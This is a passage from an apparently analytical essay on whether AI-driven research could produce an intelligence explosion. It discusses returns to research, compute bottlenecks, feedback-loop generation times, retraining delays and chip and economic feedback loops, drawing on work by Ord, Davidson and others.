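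Their second estimate measures compute by the number of experiments it can run at close to the size of the largest models. Those models grew so quickly that each such experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even as computing got cheaper. The companies kept buying experiments instead of shifting their spending to researchers, and the estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

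The two results differ because of an assumption about what researchers can learn from small models. If tests on small models reliably show how an idea will work on large ones, cheaper compute means more experiments. If only tests on near-frontier models are informative, each experiment needs more compute as the largest models grow. A company with enough research compute for one full-scale run could instead run a thousand experiments, each using a thousandth of the compute, if the small experiments were as informative.

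Neither estimate is strong evidence. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Their second model therefore assumes a constant number of near-frontier experiments, although that number is one of the things that had to be measured. They acknowledge that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, cite a very different estimate for the same company and year, in which experiments took 90 percent of research and development compute and final training runs only 10 percent. They describe Whitfill and Wu's findings as inconclusive. In a note from METR (2026), Whitfill and Cunningham list experiments among several possible bottlenecks and say that the evidence is not overwhelming for any of them.

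Davidson and Daniel Eth, in their paper for Forethought, also consider it plausible that researchers could work around a shortage of experimental compute. Better researchers can choose experiments more carefully and stop the bad ones early. They may also get better at predicting how large models will behave from tests on small ones, which would let them run more useful experiments on the same chips. Whitfill and Wu's model leaves out this gain because it holds that skill constant. Some improvements, such as better tools around an existing model, need no large training run.

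Another reply is that a limit calculated from today's budgets assumes companies have already found the right balance between researchers and chips. If a laboratory had today's chips but only one researcher, that researcher's salary would be a tiny part of the budget, yet a second researcher might nearly double the rate of progress. If real laboratories are short of good researchers, extra AI labour will add more to progress than labour's share of spending suggests.

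These replies make a hard limit less likely, but they don't show that compute is unimportant. If the elasticity is 1 and labour has a weight of one third, a loop with r = 1.2 ends up well below the threshold and progress slows, with each doubling taking 41 percent longer than the last. A thousandfold improvement that starts with a six-month doubling then takes about 37 years instead of three. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* also gives compute a weight of two thirds and finds that this cuts effective returns to about a third of their value, which puts them below 1. In this example, compute would leave the loop just below the threshold only if r were just under 3, and nothing in the argument makes that value especially likely.

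Experiments also take time, and long training runs limit how quickly each round of self-improvement can finish. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) finds that growth can't approach infinity in finite time unless the time needed to produce each new generation of AI rapidly approaches zero.

### Ceilings

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* says that real progress, unlike progress in simple models, will eventually reach a limit. Such a limit would prevent an intelligence explosion only if progress reached it before the explosion began.

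Any limit on intelligence itself is probably far too high to stop progress short of the threshold. The human brain evolved to fit through a birth canal and run on about 20 watts, and there is no obvious reason why the best possible mind should face the same restrictions. Physical limits on energy, materials and chip design also seem far off for a software loop, which doesn't add chips, though they would matter to a much larger industrial expansion.

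Algorithms are a more serious candidate, but their record so far shows no ceiling nearby. According to Cunningham and colleagues, algorithmic progress between 2019 and 2026 cut the training needed to match OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 by a factor of about 700. But some of this progress may have depended on growing computing power. They cite an estimate that algorithms improved 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold a year for small ones. If new algorithms help mainly at ever larger scales, a loop with a fixed stock of chips would lose some of these gains. This would lower r, and if r would otherwise have been slightly above 1, the loop could fall just below the threshold.

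Training data could run short sooner. Cunningham and colleagues list high-quality data as a possible bottleneck, but also cite work arguing that most algorithmic progress lets models get more from the data they have. The limit would probably affect some subjects much more than others. Liu and colleagues describe systems that write their own reasoning problems and check the answers by running code, so they can keep producing training data. An AI can't learn how a drug affects patients over ten years this way, because someone has to measure the effects. AI research lies in between, since a model can produce new data about training methods but needs compute to do so.

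The lowest limit on progress may come from the starting system's own design. Eurisko and the self-optimising compiler stalled long before they reached any limit on software in general. A language model that rewrites its own tools might stall too if its real weakness lay in its training. This kind of limit could easily fall below the threshold, but it applies to only one design, and people or a different AI can start again from another.

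### The case for slowing

Other sceptics expect many sources of friction rather than a single barrier. The essay *Lossy self-improvement* describes a loop in which AI does much of the development work but friction keeps weakening the feedback. As a company puts more agents and compute on a problem, the agents repeat more of one another's work. The essay also discusses the "complexity brake" proposed by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who argued that each advance in understanding intelligence makes the next one harder. In the growth law, the repetition lowers λ and the brake raises β. Both reduce r, but neither argument establishes whether r ends up at 0.9 or 0.3.

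Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* also relies on ideas getting harder to find, on bottlenecks and on physical limits. It adds that exponential growth in computing power can bring only roughly linear gains in performance, as it has in the ratings of the best chess programs. If intelligence behaves the same way, even a rapid increase in resources might produce only steady improvement.

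This argument depends on the scale used to measure progress. Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results and rises by a roughly constant number of points each time training compute multiplies by ten. The same progress looks linear on the index and exponential if one takes the exponential of each score. The choice of scale doesn't change the strength of the feedback loop, which depends on how much a gain speeds up research, not on how many points it is worth. Thorstad's evidence would count against an explosion if those steady gains also did little for research, but chess ratings can't show whether they did.

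In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the writer and futurist Ramez Naam (2026) argues that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He thinks that keeping up the present pace already takes exponentially more resources, and that better AI may be needed just to avoid slowing down. Naam still expects AI to improve faster than nearly any other technology, and admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it. Noah Smith, the economics blogger who published the essay, finds the case cogent but thinks it rests on many assumptions.

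Naam draws on the model by Cunningham and colleagues, but their own rough calculation gives a much smaller gap. They estimate that for acceleration to sustain itself, a one-point rise on the capabilities index would have to make AI research 15 percent more productive. Since coding agents arrived, a one-point rise has made it about 9 percent more productive, and they see signs that this figure is rising. By that estimate, the loop needs to be about 1.7 times stronger rather than five or ten times.

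The size of the gap matters even if the loop never crosses the threshold, because feedback still amplifies growth from outside inputs, such as larger staffs. If the loop's strength, G, stays constant below the threshold of 1, the loop eventually multiplies the growth rate from those inputs by 1/(1 − G). At Naam's estimate, AI's contribution to its own development would speed up progress by about 11 to 25 percent. A G of 9/15, or 0.6, would make progress two and a half times as fast, and a G of 0.95 would make it twenty times as fast.

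## How much depends on the length of the feedback loop?

The growth law assumes that feedback is instant, so every AI researcher becomes more productive the moment the software improves. But developers have to turn an improvement into a working system before it can help with research. The time from one improved system to the next is called the generation time. In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argues that researchers have neglected generation time, and that the most extreme kind of explosion looks much harder to achieve once it is included.

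Ord starts from the growth law under full automation, dA/dt = k · A^(1+λ−β), where k combines the constants. If r is above 1, A reaches infinity on a definite date. Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field expects this to happen literally, but such a curve can still describe real progress well for a while, just as an exponential curve describes the early growth of a population that later levels off.

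### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

If the doubling time keeps shrinking toward zero, growth is faster than exponential, but it doesn't necessarily reach infinity in a finite time.

Suppose capability takes a year to double the first time, and each later doubling takes 10 percent less time than the last. All the doublings then take ten years in total, so the curve has a vertical asymptote, a date by which capability passes every finite level. Ord calls this singular growth. Now suppose the doublings take a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on. These times also shrink towards zero, but their total has no limit. The first ten doublings take 2.9 years, the first thousand 7.5 years and the first million 14.4 years. Capability then grows faster than any exponential but is still finite on any given date.

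The growth law can't produce this second pattern while r is constant, because each doubling is then a fixed fraction shorter than the one before. Ord shows that other equations can, such as dA/dt = k · A · log(A). This might apply if A is the number of AI researchers and each one's productivity rises in proportion to the logarithm of that number. He admits that such cases are rare among continuous equations, and that duplicated work or harder ideas could easily rule them out. They are much more common when improvement comes in steps.

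### Why a minimum loop time rules out infinity

The howl from a microphone near a loudspeaker gets louder in steps, although it seems continuous. If the two are 30 metres apart, each step lasts about a tenth of a second, the time sound takes to travel between them. Physicists can usually ignore steps this short, but in AI research each step may last months or years.

If every trip round the feedback loop takes at least some fixed time, only a finite number of trips fit before any given date. Each trip adds a finite amount, so the total is also finite, however large the steps are. For example, software with an efficiency of 10 that squares its efficiency every six months would go to 100, then 10,000, then 100 million. After five years its efficiency would be a 1 followed by 1,024 zeros, which is still finite.

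Ord turns this into a theorem with two conditions. For capability to reach infinity by a definite date, the generation times must add up to a finite total and the gains must add up to infinity. Exceeding one condition can't make up for failing the other. Loops that take a year, half a year, a quarter and so on meet the first condition, because they total two years. Even a constant gain per loop would then produce singular growth.

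The theorem is a poor guide to how dramatic growth would be in practice, as two of Ord's examples show. In both, the first loop takes a year. In the first example, the nth loop takes 1/n of a year and multiplies A by 2^A. If A starts at 1, four loops raise it to a 620-digit number in just over two years, but it never reaches infinity because the loops don't shorten quickly enough. In the second, the nth loop takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A. A reaches infinity after about 101 years, but after 64 years it has grown by only about 100. The first process would be far more worrying to anyone concerned about losing control of AI, even though it has no singularity.

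*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar result by adding a delay to the growth law. The amount of AI labour depends on how good the software was some fixed time ago, because new ideas take time to deploy, while the difficulty of finding ideas depends on how good the software is now. Any fixed delay prevents software from becoming infinitely good in finite time. But with a three-month delay and r at 1.386, the logarithm of A eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. Software that had already doubled ten times would have doubled twenty times about six months later, and forty times about six months after that.

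The delay doesn't change the returns threshold. If r is below 1, their equation gives the same long-run growth as the version without a delay. If r is exactly 1, growth is still exponential but slower. With β = 1, a three-month delay would lengthen a six-month doubling time to just under eight months. This agrees with Burtsev's finding that the delay affects how fast gains amplify but not whether they do.

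### When the loop stops getting shorter

Suppose successive loops take 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and each makes AI 10 percent more capable. If the loops kept halving, an infinite number of them would fit into a year. But if no loop can take less than a month, there are twelve loops a year after the first three, and capability grows by a factor of 1.1^12, or about 3.1, every year. At the original pace of two loops a year, it would have grown by only 21 percent a year. Growth no longer accelerates once loops reach the one-month limit, but capability still increases a thousandfold in about six years.

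Ord thinks a minimum generation time of this kind is particularly likely, and describes four phases that could follow from it:

- People do the research, and capability grows exponentially at human speed.
- AI takes over more of the work and shortens the loop, so growth accelerates.
- The loop reaches its minimum length, and growth settles into a much faster exponential at machine speed.
- Capability approaches a ceiling and levels off.

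The second phase would be an intelligence explosion if it lasted long enough. In a stall just below an explosion, it would end almost as soon as it began. For example, the feedback loop might shorten from twelve months to ten, making progress a fifth faster, and then shorten no further. This would resemble a last-task stall in which waiting is the last task.

This would require the minimum generation time to be close to the present one, but AI seems able to speed up too much of the loop for that. In 2025, Forethought estimated that a leading training run takes about three months and that leading models are released one to two years apart. Suppose a loop takes fifteen months, including three for training. If AI made everything except training instant, progress would be five times as fast. Ord warns that even a constant speed-up could be dangerous. If AI made research ten times as fast, the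 world would get a decade of progress every year.

The generation time could also get longer. Liu and colleagues point out that larger gains in one generation don't necessarily shorten the next, and that validating new systems may take more work. If each loop improved the software by 10 percent but took 10 percent longer than the last because of extra testing, growth would be linear. That slowdown would come from the extra testing, not from a minimum loop time.

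The machine-speed exponential also requires every loop to bring the same percentage gain, which is as delicate a balance as r = 1. If the gains grow, progress continues to accelerate even though the loop can't get any shorter. In one of Ord's examples, capability grows by 10 percent in the first month, 20 percent in the second, 30 percent in the third and so on. After a year it is about 310 times as high, without any loop taking less than a month. If the gains shrink, progress slows. Ord acknowledges that other patterns are possible, though he finds a constant percentage quite plausible. A minimum generation time therefore limits acceleration from shorter loops but not from larger gains, so it doesn't by itself keep a loop below the threshold.

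### Fast loops and slow loops

AI research contains many feedback loops, and the time each cycle takes varies greatly. The fastest loops change only the scaffold, the program around a model that gives it instructions and tools. Ord suggests an AI could redesign its scaffold in seconds. A better method of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns most of its abilities, takes months to produce benefits. A new chip design can't be used until a factory makes the chips. The slowest loop in his comparison involves developing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique that prints the finest patterns on advanced chips. That could take decades.

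Each short feedback loop improves only a small part of what makes AI good at research, so short loops may be less likely to lead to an explosion than they first appear. Ord expects that an agent repeatedly redesigning its own scaffold would find some improvements and then run out, because the model inside stays the same.

Fast loops may then speed up progress for a while without setting its long-run pace. Suppose each newly trained model can become five times as useful with a better scaffold, and AI finds this scaffold within days. Developers get the fivefold gain almost immediately, but have to wait months for the next model before they can gain more. Since the old model had a good scaffold too, the improvement from one generation to the next comes entirely from training. Scaffolding would make every generation five times as useful but leave the growth rate across generations unchanged.

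This depends on how much each model can still be improved after pretraining. Eth and Davidson cite an analysis in which a single innovation applied after pretraining often improved performance on particular tasks as much as five times the training compute would. They also suggest that AI researchers might learn to modify parts of an existing model directly, or find a new approach to AI that needs little training. If fast feedback loops could change the model itself in these ways, they might continue for much longer.

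### Retraining from scratch

If AI researchers can't avoid long training runs, they may be able to shorten them. Suppose training takes two months and better algorithms make it thirty times as efficient. Eth and Davidson suggest that developers could use a factor of three to cut the next run to about three weeks and the other factor of ten to train a more powerful model. If every run can be somewhat shorter than the last, they argue, retraining would probably delay a software intelligence explosion rather than prevent it.

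Ord's theorem adds a stricter requirement for infinite growth, which is that the total length of all the training runs must be finite. Runs of a year, half a year, a third of a year and so on keep getting shorter, but their total is infinite, so they could never produce a singularity. Ord also expects training times to reach some minimum in practice. That wouldn't refute Eth and Davidson, whose argument needs only a long period of acceleration, but once runs stopped getting shorter, the acceleration would have to end or come from larger gains per run.

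Davidson's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), which he describes as a rough research note, estimates the size of the delay. He asks how many times software efficiency must double before the pace of software progress doubles. His median estimate without retraining is about five. With retraining, developers also need to halve the length of a training run, which they can do by using one more doubling for speed instead of for a better model, so the estimate rises to about six.

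This accounting also explains why retraining can't block an acceleration that would otherwise happen. If the pace would double after some finite number of software doublings without retraining, it will double after one more with retraining. Retraining matters least near the threshold. If λ = 1 and r = 1.01, it raises the number of software doublings needed to double the pace from about 101 to 102. It matters most in the fastest scenarios. If the pace would otherwise double with every doubling of software, retraining halves the rate of acceleration.

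The argument assumes that twice as many chips can train a model in half the time. Davidson notes that if they can't, retraining could slow an explosion much more. He also treats research and training as separate steps, although in practice developers keep improving algorithms while a model trains, which shortens the delay.

His spreadsheet models give longer delays. Each delay is the number of months from full automation, when software progress is already about ten times as fast as in 2025, until capability in the model becomes infinite.

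| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First training run takes 30 days | First training run takes 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

The two methods differ because the simple argument assumes that developers shorten training gradually as research speeds up. In the spreadsheet with 100-day runs, full automation arrives before they have shortened it. Retraining would therefore matter more if automation came suddenly. Either way, retraining delays an intelligence explosion by months and doesn't cause a lasting stall.

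Three months is as much a choice as a technical limit. Eth and Davidson point out that developers weigh the value of finishing early against the cost of computing power. During very fast progress, a model would soon be out of date, so developers would have a strong reason to accept shorter runs even before rivals forced them to.

### Why measurements may not settle it

Ord argues that measurements over a finite range can't show which side of the threshold for an explosion a process is on without strong assumptions about the rest of the curve. Whether growth becomes singular depends on the whole path, including stretches nobody has observed yet, and not only on a constant r that researchers could measure. For example, a loop that has been getting shorter every year could be about to reach its minimum length.

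He still counts measured returns as evidence. If doubling A more than doubles the rate of progress over some range, that favours an explosion, and the opposite result counts against one. He would also check whether returns are rising or falling, and how far and how fast the generation time can fall. He therefore suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for later training on problems with checkable answers.

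Doubling times alone don't show the generation time, which is how long each feedback loop takes. A loop that doubles capability every second has the same doubling time as one that quadruples it every two seconds. But if neither loop can get any shorter, the doubling time can fall only through larger and larger gains per loop, which could never lead to a singularity.

The choice of measure can mislead too. METR's time horizon tracks the length of the tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take people. Ord compares it to the average time a machine runs before it fails. If a system's failure rate falls from 1 percent an hour to zero, the average time between failures rises from 100 hours to infinity, although the system has only gone from fairly reliable to perfectly reliable. Similarly, an AI with an infinite time horizon would never fail at the kind of tasks METR tests, but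 it could still be worse than people at skills outside the test, such as learning on the job.

Even with a perfect measure, an observer might have to wait a long time to tell accelerating progress from steady exponential growth. Li and colleagues calculate how many improvements the observer would have to see to do this with a 5 percent chance of error. They make the task unrealistically easy, since their observer sees every new idea as it arrives and knows the starting pace and how fast the acceleration would be. If r is 1.386, software initially doubles about every four and a half months, and each idea improves it by 10 percent, the observer needs 30 ideas. These take about eleven months to arrive, leaving between four and seven months before the model reaches infinity. If each idea doubles efficiency, the observer needs only nine, but they take about seventeen months to arrive and leave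 less than three months.

The wait is much longer when r is near the threshold of 1. If each idea raises software efficiency by 10 percent and β is close to 1, their formula implies that an observer would need about 70 ideas, or about ten doublings of efficiency, to distinguish r = 1.1 from r = 1. Distinguishing r = 1.01 from r = 1 would take about 330 ideas, or 45 doublings, and r would almost certainly change over that many doublings.

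## Could better chips and more money lift a stalled software loop over the threshold?

A software loop, by definition, runs on a fixed stock of chips, but companies keep buying more chips and engineers keep making better ones. Even without AI's help, this growth in computing power would end the kind of stall in which progress keeps slowing.

If r is below 1 and the compute that runs the AI researchers doubles at regular intervals, the growth law implies that software eventually doubles r/(1 − r) times for every doubling of compute. That is once at r = 0.5 and nine times at r = 0.9. For example, suppose r = 0.9, λ = 1, and software is doubling twice a year when AI takes over all the research. With a fixed stock of chips, progress slows to just over one doubling a year after five years. If compute doubles every year, progress speeds up to about eight doublings a year over the same period and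 eventually levels off at nine.

This speed-up depends on a supply of chips from outside the loop, so it isn't an explosion. But AI could also help design the chips and earn the money to pay for them, and the supply would then grow faster as AI improved. Davidson and colleagues work out when this larger loop can keep accelerating.

### How two weak loops can make a strong one

In the simplest version of their model, progress in each of two fields speeds up research in the other. Growth becomes explosive if the product of the two spillovers is greater than the product of the two fields' diminishing returns.

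The two fields could be software and chips. Let S be software efficiency and H chip quality, meaning computing power per dollar. AI does a share f_S of the tasks in software research and a share f_H of those in chip research, while spending on chips stays constant. The amount of AI labour is then proportional to S · H. If λ = 1, the growth rates are proportional to

software: (S · H)^f_S · S^(−β_S)

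chips: (S · H)^f_H · H^(−β_H)

Better software adds AI labour, which speeds up software research with exponent f_S, but it also makes new ideas harder to find, with exponent β_S. The net drag is β_S − f_S. Better chips add AI labour without using up ideas about software, so their spillover into software is the full f_S. In chip research, the drag is β_H − f_H and the spillover from software is f_H. If both drags are positive, each loop slows down on its own. Together they accelerate if

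f_S · f_H > (β_S − f_S) · (β_H − f_H)

For example, suppose AI does all the research in both fields and β is 1.5 in each, so r is only about 0.67. Both drags are 0.5 and both spillovers are 1. Chip quality growth of 1 percent a year can then support software growth of 2 percent, which can support chip growth of 4 percent, and so on. Growth in both fields keeps accelerating, although each would slow down without the other.

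Multiplying out the brackets gives a simpler form of the same condition:

f_S/β_S + f_H/β_H > 1

Since r = 1/β when λ = 1, each field contributes its own r times the share of its research that AI does.

### The rest of the economy

The full model adds general research, which improves technology outside AI, and the production of goods and services, which pays for the chips. The condition for explosive growth becomes

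f_S/β_S + f_H/β_H + f_Y + f_A/(ℓ · β_A) > 1

Each term measures one route by which more AI labour leads to still more AI labour:

- f_S/β_S is the route through software, which lets the same chips run more AI workers.
- f_H/β_H is the route through chip quality, which lets the same money buy more computing power.
- f_Y is the share of tasks that AI does in ordinary production. More AI workers produce more output, and the economy invests part of it in chips that run more AI workers.
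- f_A/(ℓ · β_A) is the route through general research, where ℓ is the share of national income that goes to labour. Dividing by ℓ makes the term larger, because better technology also leads people to build more machines and buildings, which raise output again.

Davidson and colleagues take their values of β from earlier studies of research productivity: about 1 for software, 0.2 for chips and 3.1 for general research. With a fixed research staff, each doubling therefore cuts the yearly percentage gain by half in software, 13 percent in chips and almost 90 percent in general research.

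If AI does the same share f of the tasks in every field it enters, and the labour share is 0.6, the condition gives these thresholds:

| Where AI does the share f of tasks | Sum of the terms | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Software research only | f | 100 percent |
| Chip research only | 5f | 20 percent |
| Software and chip research | 6f | 17 percent |
| All research and production | 7.5f | 13 percent |

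The last row is also 13 percent for any labour share between 0.5 and 0.7. Fully automated software is almost exactly at the threshold by itself, so a small contribution from any other source would push it over.

Chips have the largest effect on the result. Automating a task in chip research counts five times as much as automating one in producing final goods, and about nine times as much as one in general research. (*Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues' short summary of their paper, puts the first figure at about ten, but the paper itself gives five.) Chip research has this weight because chips improved very quickly for a long time, and the thresholds rise if that pace doesn't continue. With a β of 1 for chips, the threshold would be 28 percent across all sectors, 50 percent for software and chip research together, and 100 percent for chip research alone.

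### Growth near the threshold

As AI takes over more tasks, long-run growth rises slowly at first and then very steeply. Davidson and colleagues calculate that automating about 8 percent of tasks in every sector would double long-run growth, while automating 13 percent would make it explosive.

The terms of the condition show why. They add up to 0.6 at 8 percent automation and 0.9 at 12 percent. Below the threshold, feedback in a loop multiplies growth from outside it, which here comes from a growing human workforce, and the multiplier rises steeply as the sum approaches 1. A simple version of the calculation gives long-run growth 2.3 times as fast at 8 percent automation, 3.7 times at 10 percent and about 9 times at 12 percent. Growth at 12 percent automation would be too fast for most people to call a stall, even though the economy could remain below the threshold.

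Growth eventually approaches these rates, but it can do so very slowly. Growth can also be slow just above the threshold, where Davidson and colleagues warn that output may take many decades to reach infinity. In the single loop with r = 1.01, output reached infinity after about 146 times the length of the first doubling. If the first doubling took two years, roughly the historical pace for chips, that would be almost three centuries.

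Their simulation reaches infinity much sooner because it starts further above the threshold and at the pace of recent AI progress. In it, AI does all software research and 5 percent of the tasks everywhere else, and the singularity comes within six years. The sum is about 1.33, with 1 from software, 0.25 from chip research, and about 0.08 from production and general research together. So AI's 5 percent share of chip research tasks accounts for most of the difference between a software loop at the threshold and an explosion within six years.

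### When some tasks hold up the others

These thresholds are so low mainly because no task in the model can become a bottleneck. Davidson and colleagues assume an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1 between tasks, so AI labour keeps the same weight in research no matter how abundant it becomes. If AI does a fifth of chip research, every tenfold increase in AI labour raises total research effort by 58 percent.

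That can't happen in the earlier project of ten month-long tasks done one after another. If AI does two of the tasks at human speed, they take up a fifth of the project's time. If AI becomes ten times as fast, those two tasks take up only 2.4 percent, and speeding it up further saves very little time. For AI's tasks to take up a fifth of the time again, AI would have to do about 71 percent of all the tasks, or about 96 percent if it were a hundred times as fast.

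With bottlenecks, automating a fixed share of tasks doesn't guarantee an explosion. A loop can start above the threshold and drop below it simply because AI has become very good at the tasks it already does. The loop stays above the threshold only if AI keeps taking over new tasks quickly enough to compensate. Davidson and colleagues consider bottlenecks an important part of the economics of AI, but they show that sufficiently fast automation would still produce explosive growth. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) cite this result as indirect evidence that hard-to-automate tasks need not prevent an explosion. They add that nobody has data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much they would slow progress.

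The history of chip design gives some reason to take bottlenecks seriously. Engineers have long used better chips to run better design tools, which is a feedback loop of the kind in the model. Without bottlenecks, chip progress should have accelerated once computers did a fifth of the research. It didn't. Either computers did less than a fifth of the work, or the tasks left to people held up the rest. (Chip β could also have been higher than 0.2, but then chips would have improved more slowly than they did.)

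The six-year figure also leaves out generation time. Chan and colleagues point out that for hardware this usually includes years of manufacturing and construction. Even a very strong chip loop can take a decade to complete a few cycles.

### How far the slower loops have got

AI already helps to design chips. OpenAI reports that Jalapeño, a chip it developed with the semiconductor company Broadcom, went from initial design to tape-out (when the finished design goes to the factory) in nine months, partly because OpenAI's own models sped up the work. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), who tested the chip, count about 16 months from the hiring of the first team members to tape-out, which they still call extremely fast. We can't tell from either figure how much time AI saved.

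OpenAI's Jalapeño chip runs already-trained models. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026), it isn't designed for training new ones, so OpenAI remains highly dependent on Nvidia and other suppliers. Such a chip could still strengthen a software loop by running the AI models that do research and freeing other chips for their experiments.

The three main companies that sell chip-design software, Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens, all offer AI agents. *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* (Downing, 2026) reports that they mean different things by "autonomous" and that the agents still rely on older tools. OpenAI and Synopsys are also developing a specialised model to operate chip-design tools, according to *OpenAI and Synopsys partner to build "GPT-Synopsys" for autonomous chip design* (Uko, 2026). But much of the improvement in chips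 comes from new materials, manufacturing processes and factory equipment, which researchers have to physically build and test.

In the investment loop, the owners of AI chips spend their profits on more chips. *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, an article from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes a hypothetical chip that costs about $2 an hour to run and does the work of a human professional, which could bring in $20 or even $200 an hour. The article argues that the evidence for this loop is stronger than for the algorithmic one. These profit margins would shrink, though, as millions of AI workers competed to sell the same kind of work.

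Cunningham and colleagues point out that the loop can run through one company's revenue as well as through the whole economy, and that it already does. A single company can grow by buying chips that others would have bought, but the industry as a whole can grow only as fast as factories make chips and builders put up data centres.

Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* reports that the five largest cloud-computing companies made about $380 billion of capital investments in 2025, and cites an estimate of $755 billion for 2026. If that doubled every year, it would pass $24 trillion in 2031, which is most of what the US economy now produces in a year. Investment can't outgrow the economy for long unless AI makes the economy itself grow much faster. Cunningham and colleagues call the risk that it won't "running out of GDP", and note that AI companies' budgets depend more on investors' expectations than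 on current revenue. Spending can therefore rise before AI has added much to output, and can fall if the output doesn't come.

Local opposition is another limit. It led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to a report cited by Cunningham and colleagues. The projects cancelled over three years were worth $85 billion, about a ninth of the estimated investment for 2026 alone. Cancellations on this scale would slow the loop a little but not stop it.

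### Forethought's odds

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) give separate odds for three loops in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, which they call a rough research note. They assume that AI and robots have fully automated the work in each loop, and they leave out regulation and other human obstacles, so their overall odds would be lower.

| Loop | Chance that it can sustain acceleration |
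|---|---|
| Software alone | about 50 percent |
| Chip technology alone | about 65 percent |
| Chip production alone | about 80 percent |
| Software and chip technology together | about 75 percent |
| All three together | about 90 percent |

The paper puts r at around 1 for software. For chip technology, it starts with an r of 5, as in the economic model, and adjusts it roughly in several steps. It lowers r to 3 because human thought is only about 60 percent of what goes into chip research, then doubles it to 6 because better chips also allow developers to train more capable models. It reduces r to 4 as the easy improvements run out, and lowers it again to allow for experts who believe that the present kind of chip is close to its physical limits. This leaves r "comfortably above 1". Because each of these steps is a judgement, the 65 percent is also a judgement.

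The case for chip production is simpler. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and chip factories, which already puts r at 1, and any improvement in the robots pushes it higher. The economic model gives the same result, because full automation of production makes f_Y equal to 1. Trammell and Korinek, reviewing the economics of full automation, similarly find that automating production alone would raise the growth rate dramatically, while automating research alone might not. Scarce raw materials could limit this growth, although Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill argue that innovation has more than made up for scarcity in the past.

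The r values of the three loops add up, like the terms in the condition, so the combined odds are higher. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill put them at 90 percent. If the loops were independent, the chance that at least one could sustain acceleration alone would be about 97 percent, even before counting cases where weak loops combine. Their estimate is lower because the loops could fail for the same reason. For instance, all three would be weaker if more intelligence added little to research.

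The loops would also start at different times. According to Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion*, AI will probably automate software research first and chip production last. A software loop that fell short of the threshold could therefore slow down for years before the others started.

### What a lasting stall would need

A software loop just below the threshold needs the least help to cross it. If AI does all software research with r = 0.9, the other terms in the condition have to add only 0.1. The table shows what share of chip research AI would have to do to make up the difference without help from the rest of the economy.

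| r for software | Share of chip research needed if r for chips is 5 | Share needed if r for chips is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1 percent | 5 percent |
| 0.9 | 2 percent | 10 percent |
| 0.7 | 6 percent | 30 percent |
| 0.5 | 10 percent | 50 percent |

An AI good enough to do all software research could surely do a few percent of chip research. Bottlenecks would raise the share needed, and a loop barely over the threshold would accelerate very slowly. Still, a stall that depends only on r being slightly below 1 looks fragile.

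Such a slowdown would continue only if the supply of compute stopped growing, or nearly stopped, because even steady growth in compute gives steady growth in software. Physical limits on chips wouldn't be enough on their own, since companies could still build more chips. Shortages of electricity or money might be enough, and so might a political decision to stop building data centres.

More chips might also raise a ceiling on software. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms help only as far as the available training compute allows. With a fixed stock of chips, capability would level off at a limit. In their example, that limit rises with the square of the compute, so ten times as many chips would raise it a hundredfold. More chips would relieve a shortage of compute for experiments, too.

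A last-task stall is harder to end with more chips and money. If research has to wait for people to decide which experiments are worth running, more chips will produce more results for the same people to consider. Labs could hire more people with the right judgement, but the supply of such people can't grow quickly. But the extra chips would also be used to train larger models, and one of those might learn the missing task. A last-task stall could outlast the growth of the chip supply only if models trained on far more compute than any in use when the stall began still couldn't do the task.

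## How close do estimates place AI research to the threshold?

A software loop needs help from chips and money only if its own returns, r, fall short of the threshold, so the value of r matters a great deal. Nobody can measure r in a fully automated loop yet, because none exists. Researchers instead estimate it from years when people did the research, and assume that automated researchers would run into the same diminishing returns.

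Under the growth law, a field whose research input grows steadily settles into r doublings of efficiency for each doubling of input. So

r = growth rate of software efficiency / growth rate of research input

If efficiency doubles every nine months and the number of researchers doubles every year, for example, r is 12/9, or about 1.33.

Cunningham and colleagues take algorithmic efficiency to triple each year, and assume that research input, a mix of staff and experimental compute, triples too. That makes r equal to 1. They also cite estimates of efficiency growth ranging from 1.5-fold a year for small models to tenfold a year for the whole development process. If research input still triples, r would be about 0.4 at the low end and 2.1 at the high end.

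The formula also assumes that growth has reached a steady rate. Leading AI companies began hiring much faster after ChatGPT came out in late 2022, but under the growth law, efficiency takes a while to respond to faster hiring, so an estimate made in the meantime would be too low. Research input has since become harder to measure because AI does some of the work. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute running internal coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months.

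### The published values

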